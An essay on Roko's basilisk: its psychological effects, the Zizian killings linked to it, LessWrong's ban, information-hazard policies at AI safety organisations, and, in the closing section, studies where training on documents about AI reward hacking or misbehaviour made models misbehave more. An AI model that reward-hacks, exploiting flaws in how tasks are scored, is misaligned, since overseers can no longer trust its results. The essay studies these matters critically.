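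The basilisk also resembles what psychologists call thought-action fusion, the feeling that thinking of something terrible makes it more likely to happen or is as bad as doing it. Ordinarily, a therapist can point out that thoughts don't have such power. But Roko's argument offers a reason to believe that they do in this case, because thinking about the AI supposedly gives it a motive to punish.

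Clinicians have long associated thought-action fusion with OCD. But Hezel (2017), in a Harvard dissertation, found similar patterns in people who had only social anxiety disorder, and concluded that such thoughts are not sufficient to produce OCD. If thought-action fusion resembles the basilisk more than superficially, people without OCD could be vulnerable too. Hezel did not study the basilisk, however, and a resemblance is weaker evidence than a clinician's report on a patient would be. One LessWrong commenter thought the idea could harm only readers who accepted a number of the blog's ideas, connected them in a particular way, and were "obsessive in just the wrong way".

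In 2010, Yudkowsky advised people not to think in any detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. The advice makes some sense as decision theory, but a frightened person may find it hard to follow. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students not to think of a white bear and to ring a bell whenever they did. The students kept ringing the bell, and when they were later free to think of the bear, they thought of it more often than students who had been told to think of it from the start.

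More recent work suggests that this is not inevitable. In 2023 Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson reported that people who spent three days practising blocking out thoughts of events they feared found those thoughts less vivid and less upsetting afterwards. But the participants had training, and nobody had told them that a stray thought might lead to torture. Someone who believes that will probably keep checking whether she has thought about the AI too much, and each check brings it back to mind. In a standard treatment for OCD, which is nearly the opposite of avoidance, the therapist helps the patient face the feared thought without performing any ritual to make it safe, until the thought becomes less distressing.

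### Ziz LaSota

The most serious case journalists have connected with the basilisk is that of Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 and joined the community around LessWrong. In the *New York Times* article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, Beam (2025) reports that LaSota could not stop thinking about the basilisk. LaSota wrote on her blog that she came to expect hostile AIs to join forces and torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

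LaSota described the fear in her own words, which is good evidence that the idea distressed her. But Roko imagined a benevolent AI that would punish people for doing too little to save the world, while she feared hostile AIs that would punish her for trying, so she had either altered the idea or combined it with others.

Authorities have linked six deaths since 2022 to LaSota's associates, whom others call the Zizians. Two were members of the group. One died after an attack in California on the group's landlord, who shot two of the people he said had stabbed him, and the other died in a shootout with border agents in Vermont. The other four were the landlord, who was stabbed to death in January 2025; a border agent; and the parents of a member, Michelle Zajko.

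The *Times* headline goes further than the charges. When Beam wrote in July 2025, prosecutors had suggested that LaSota was the force behind the violence but had not charged her with any killing. The charges listed a year later in ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) don't include a killing either. In Maryland she faced state charges of trespassing and illegal gun and drug possession, and a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. A judge had recently granted her lawyers' request for a competency evaluation. In November 2026 Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself in the federal case. She also faces charges of obstruction and disorderly conduct in Pennsylvania, where her lawyer has called her "wholly and unequivocally innocent". Her lawyers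 deny that she and her friends formed a cult.

Other members face more serious accusations. Early in 2026, seven of them were in jail awaiting trial in three states, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. In June, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Zajko with murdering her parents. The prosecutor admitted he had no "smoking gun" and did not know who had helped her, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Zajko denies any involvement. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to a murder charge over the Vermont shootout.

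The motives reported in these cases have no obvious connection to a future AI. The first attack on the landlord followed a long dispute over unpaid rent, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying about the attack. Zajko had fallen out with her parents and stood to inherit from them. Beam writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from "a mix of revenge and mental health problems". He also describes LaSota's depression before adolescence, her trouble keeping a job, and a sleep-deprivation technique she promoted to her circle. These other factors make it hard to isolate the effect of any one idea.

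Another idea may matter at least as much as the basilisk. According to Beam, LaSota became obsessed with an obscure theory, which she took to mean that one should never back down from a confrontation. Beam doesn't name the theory, but it sounds like a distorted version of the policy of refusing all blackmail, which Yudkowsky and others recommend as an answer to the basilisk. In theory that policy deters threats because the other side can predict it, but the landlord asked for his rent without trying to predict how anyone made decisions.

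Some people in the community blame its apocalyptic talk about AI more generally. Anna Salamon, who runs the Center for Applied Rationality, where LaSota attended workshops, told Beam that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or extinction already creates some of the dynamics of a doomsday cult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw LaSota as a dangerous person who had latched on to the movement, and estimated a roughly 55% chance that she would otherwise be leading a different cult.

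## The ban and later policies: what happens when a community suppresses an idea

Few people seem to have acted on Roko's argument, but many reacted to Yudkowsky's attempt to suppress it. Most of the ban's history happened in public, so it is easier to check than the argument's effects on individual readers.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's angry reply to Roko was partly in capitals and included the line "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, he deleted the post and the discussion beneath it within four hours. In a notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which he considered reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false. He also banned further comments on the topic. Roko left the site and deleted everything else he had written there.

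The ban lasted about five years. Moderators removed whole strings of comments, and users who wanted to discuss the idea resorted to hinting at "the Forbidden Post". A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor described the affair in RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that the site's users accepted the argument, and told readers that "they really do believe that". The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the subject for several years.

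In late 2010 a user called waitingforgodel retaliated, threatening in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* to increase existential risk by 0.0001% for each further act of censorship on LessWrong. The plan was to email or phone American conservatives in support of a law that, in the user's view, would make a dangerous AI more likely. Yudkowsky had deleted something that day, and the user claimed to have carried out the threat 20 minutes later. Yudkowsky ignored the threat, in line with his own theory. Other users worked out that, taken literally, it amounted to killing about 6,790 people. The percentage was a guess, and there is no sign that the messages had any effect. Still, the ban led someone who did not believe Roko's argument to deliberately try to make the world more dangerous.

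He later tried to write down his informal rules in *Meta deletion policy*. The draft had a clause on information hazards, but one user pointed out that it excluded harm to mental health, which had been a main reason for the ban. Another clause covered any topic that moderators had asked people to stop discussing, which would have justified banning any topic, including the basilisk.

About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky discussed the basilisk in an uncensored thread he started on Reddit. In 2014, *Slate* ran its article and the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the idea. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own account.

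### Should anyone have posted it?

In his 2014 defence, Yudkowsky argued mainly that readers could gain nothing from the idea and might lose something, so posting it was "a crappy thing to do" whether or not it was sound. He thought the original scenario was obviously wrong, but feared that some variant might work. He compared posting it to Langford's story, in which the villains spray-paint a mind-destroying image on walls. Roko had posted the idea even though he believed it might expose people to torture.

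If sharing the idea has no benefit, even a tiny chance of harm is reason enough not to share it. But one commenter on Bensinger's post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, argued that there was a benefit, because Roko was reporting a possible flaw in a proposed AI design and LessWrong was then the main place to discuss such flaws. Bensinger replied that anyone who took the danger seriously should have raised it privately first, and that Roko could have warned against utilitarian AIs with a more ordinary example, such as the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save several others. The commenter answered that no private channel reached everyone who might build such an AI.

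Bensinger seems right about this case. Roko was attacking Yudkowsky's proposal and, according to RationalWiki, was an intern at Yudkowsky's institute at the time, so he could have started by talking to his colleagues. However, the trolley problem would not have conveyed his specific worry that a well-meaning AI might threaten people who lived before it.

Bensinger also criticised Yudkowsky, arguing that scolding Roko in a public thread was the wrong response if it seemed plausible that someone could repair his argument, because it drew attention to an idea that Yudkowsky wanted people to ignore. If a repair did not seem plausible, continuing the ban was a poor way to teach people to handle real hazards carefully. Yudkowsky has conceded much of this. He wrote that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko, and RationalWiki quotes him as calling the removal of the post "a huge mistake".

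His defence is also a much better reason not to post the argument than to ban discussion of it for five years, because some people who had already read it had a lot to gain from hearing why it fails.

### Readers who had already seen it

The deleted discussions were full of objections to the argument, so the ban hid the objections along with the idea. That is why some worried readers wrote to RationalWiki for help.

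The ban also made the idea look more credible. One user commented on *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* that they had not taken Roko's post seriously when it appeared. They became severely distressed only later, when they learned that moderators had censored it and concluded that people they respected must think it dangerous. They also blamed much of the distress on existing anxiety, depression and isolation, so the ban was at most one cause.

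Other users in the same thread were grateful for the ban. One had never seen the argument, did not want to, and resented the people who kept bringing it up. Another had looked it up, wished they hadn't, and was glad that Yudkowsky had removed it. The ban therefore helped some people who wanted to avoid the idea but made things worse for people who already knew it. Some LessWrong users later discussed confining the subject to a single thread with a warning, which might have helped both groups.

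Open discussion also lets people correct mistakes. Yudkowsky's draft deletion policy cited a *Pokémon* episode whose flashing lights sent 685 Japanese children to hospital. He wrote that most of them had seen the flashes in news reports about the episode. Users quickly found an account in which 618 children had reached hospital within about 40 minutes of the flashes, before news programmes replayed them. Some children did fall ill after the replays, but apparently not most.

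Nobody could discuss the basilisk on LessWrong while the ban lasted, and the story grew as outsiders retold it. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares. The *Observer* later passed on a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown, and by 2021 Wikipedia stated that the post had caused breakdowns among several readers, attributing the claim to Yudkowsky. His notice about "psychological damage" may have helped start the rumour, but it did not mention breakdowns.

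### Did the ban spread the idea?

Roko's basilisk has become a standard example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it. The effect is named after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

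The best figures come from the 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, which asked people where they had read the argument:

| Where they read it | Respondents | Share of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Roko's post | 323 | 20% |
| RationalWiki | 314 | 20% |
| LessWrong's wiki | 234 | 15% |
| Word of mouth | 222 | 14% |
| Reddit | 171 | 11% |
| A news article | 71 | 4% |
| *xkcd* | 61 | 4% |
| Somewhere else | 194 | 12% |

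Four in five had come across the argument somewhere other than Roko's post. Some of the remaining 323 had probably read a copy, since the original was online for only a few hours. Only 8% had found it through the press or *xkcd*, though that share would surely be higher among the general public.

These numbers show that the ban failed to contain the idea, but not that it made the idea spread. Nobody knows how many people would have heard of the basilisk if Yudkowsky had ignored it. LessWrong users had posted many other strange extrapolations, and most were soon forgotten. In 2010, a researcher who had worked on related problems at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute judged that the deletion had led more people to read the argument. In 2014, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd* guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had brought it to "probably a hundred more people". That looks far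 too low, given that 1,267 survey respondents had read the argument elsewhere, but some of them might have come across it anyway.

The basilisk's fame has other explanations. A user answering *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) pointed out that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up LessWrong found the basilisk and put it in their articles. The idea is also a good horror story. Long after the ban ended, a character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* cited it as his reason for working on an AI. The ban probably helped here too, because a forbidden idea makes a better story than a blog post that most readers rejected.

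The famous failures are also a biased sample, because outsiders rarely hear about suppression that works. A commenter on Bensinger's post described a Reddit forum on technology where a bot removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. If quiet moderation often succeeds, the basilisk ban may have failed because of the shouting and the visible gaps in the discussion.

The episode supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a loud, unexplained ban is unlikely to make people forget what they have already read online and leaves outsiders to explain it. One case cannot show that suppression usually backfires, or that a private request to Roko would have failed. It is also weak evidence about information such as the genome of a lethal virus, where even an imperfect restriction might delay someone who wants to use it. The basilisk was unusual even for LessWrong. The Oxford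 researcher tried for half an hour to think of another topic with the same features and could not find one.

### Bostrom's advice

Bostrom's paper says that in many cases "the best response is no response". Ignorance has its own dangers, and attempts to conceal an idea can convince people that it is valuable. For some ideological hazards, where the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, he suggested giving people more information. This applies to readers who knew Roko's argument but not the objections to it.

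Bostrom also warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets use them for personal advancement. Yudkowsky had a conflict of interest, because Roko had used Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's proposal for a safe AI. Self-interest does not explain the ban very well, since the ban damaged the reputation of both Yudkowsky and his institute. But the conflict is still a reason to have someone else make such decisions, or at least review them.

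### Written policies at AI safety organisations

AI safety organisations have since adopted formal secrecy rules, mostly for research that might help other people build dangerous AI. There is no evidence that the basilisk prompted them, but they show how an organisation can restrict information under rules set in advance.

In November 2018 Yudkowsky's institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release results only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because publication would improve safety in some specific way. Its executive director, Nate Soares, gave the reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018). The main worry was that insights into how to make AI safe might also make AI more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones would.

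Soares illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts bounds on a computer's rounding errors, and publishing it would not help anyone do ordinary calculations faster. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's results resembled interval arithmetic, it should publish them widely, but if they resembled probability theory, publishing them might do harm.

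He also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, because they no longer had to consider the dangers of an idea before having it. In this respect the policy was nearly the opposite of LessWrong's ban, which stopped people who knew about a supposed hazard from discussing it with one another. Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers, and called this "a real cost".

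Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's experiment with secrecy would be useful partly because it would generate data about the consequences. Outsiders have learned little from it so far. Yudkowsky and Soares came to believe that their past research on making AI safe had failed, and the institute turned towards policy and public outreach. Readers welcomed the change in comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Without seeing the unpublished results, it is hard to judge whether secrecy slowed the research, kept something dangerous from spreading, or did neither.

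Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It covered only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, and explicitly left out risks to reputation. Staff had to label each project secret, private or public. They could discuss a secret project only with named individuals, and a private one only with named groups. The chief executive, as coordinator, had access to everything. Anyone who intentionally leaked a secret, including senior managers, would lose their job.

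The company justified these limits with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is 74%. The company also acknowledged in the policy that secrecy is stressful, and named two colleagues staff could confide in.

Readers on LessWrong worried that Conjecture's policy would delay projects when its coordinator was busy. Other critics noted that Conjecture's chief executive had previously championed open research and could presumably change his mind again, since the policy had no legal force. Conjecture had hoped that others would follow its example, but it later reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, though many people had expressed support. Anthropic has described a formal review procedure for hazardous research, but decides case by case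 what to publish.

Unlike the LessWrong ban, both policies applied before publication and to staff who knew the rules. Neither would have helped much once strangers had read a post.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning group has trouble keeping an idea secret if any member can release it alone, because the least cautious member effectively makes the decision. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people independently discover something they ought to keep to themselves, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 people, it is 92%.

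Roko's post fits this pattern quite well. According to RationalWiki, people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010. The Oxford researcher said Roko had based the post on a garbled version of work the two of them had discussed. Several people therefore knew of related ideas, and if Roko hadn't posted, someone else might have eventually. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that two of his friends had each come up with something similar on their own.

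The usual remedy is to consult others before publishing. Conjecture required every member of a project to agree before making it public, and also wanted a strong majority of trusted outsiders to agree. But a unanimity rule gives the decision to the most cautious person. If the information is safe and useful, and each of ten people has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the group will block it about 40% of the time. That may be acceptable for information about a dangerous pathogen, because a group can reconsider a delay but can't undo a publication. It seems excessive for an argument that most readers could refute within hours.

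Yudkowsky acted alone too. Consulting a few colleagues might have led him to send Roko a private message instead.

### Text that AI models read

A newer concern is that writing about dangerous AI could influence AI models, which learn from text. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The documents discussed this behaviour without demonstrating it, but the models became more likely to do it. Further training, similar to what companies give their products, removed the most serious misbehaviour.

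Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea at an earlier stage of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models that are small by current standards (6.9 billion parameters) on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs increased the rate of misaligned answers, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but did not eliminate them.

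This is a more ordinary danger than the one Roko described. The text changes the model directly during training, so nobody has to predict a future AI or accept an unusual decision theory. It also gives the AI no reason to punish the person who wrote or read the text. Neither experiment used text about the basilisk, which must make up a tiny fraction of any large model's training data.

The remedies are also less intrusive than a ban. The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed in 2025 that developers filter stories of misbehaving AI out of their training data, or outweigh them with examples of good behaviour. Filtering does not restrict what people discuss, but it could leave a model knowing less about the risks that safety researchers want its help with. Adding good examples avoids that problem, and the drop from 45% to 9% came from adding text.
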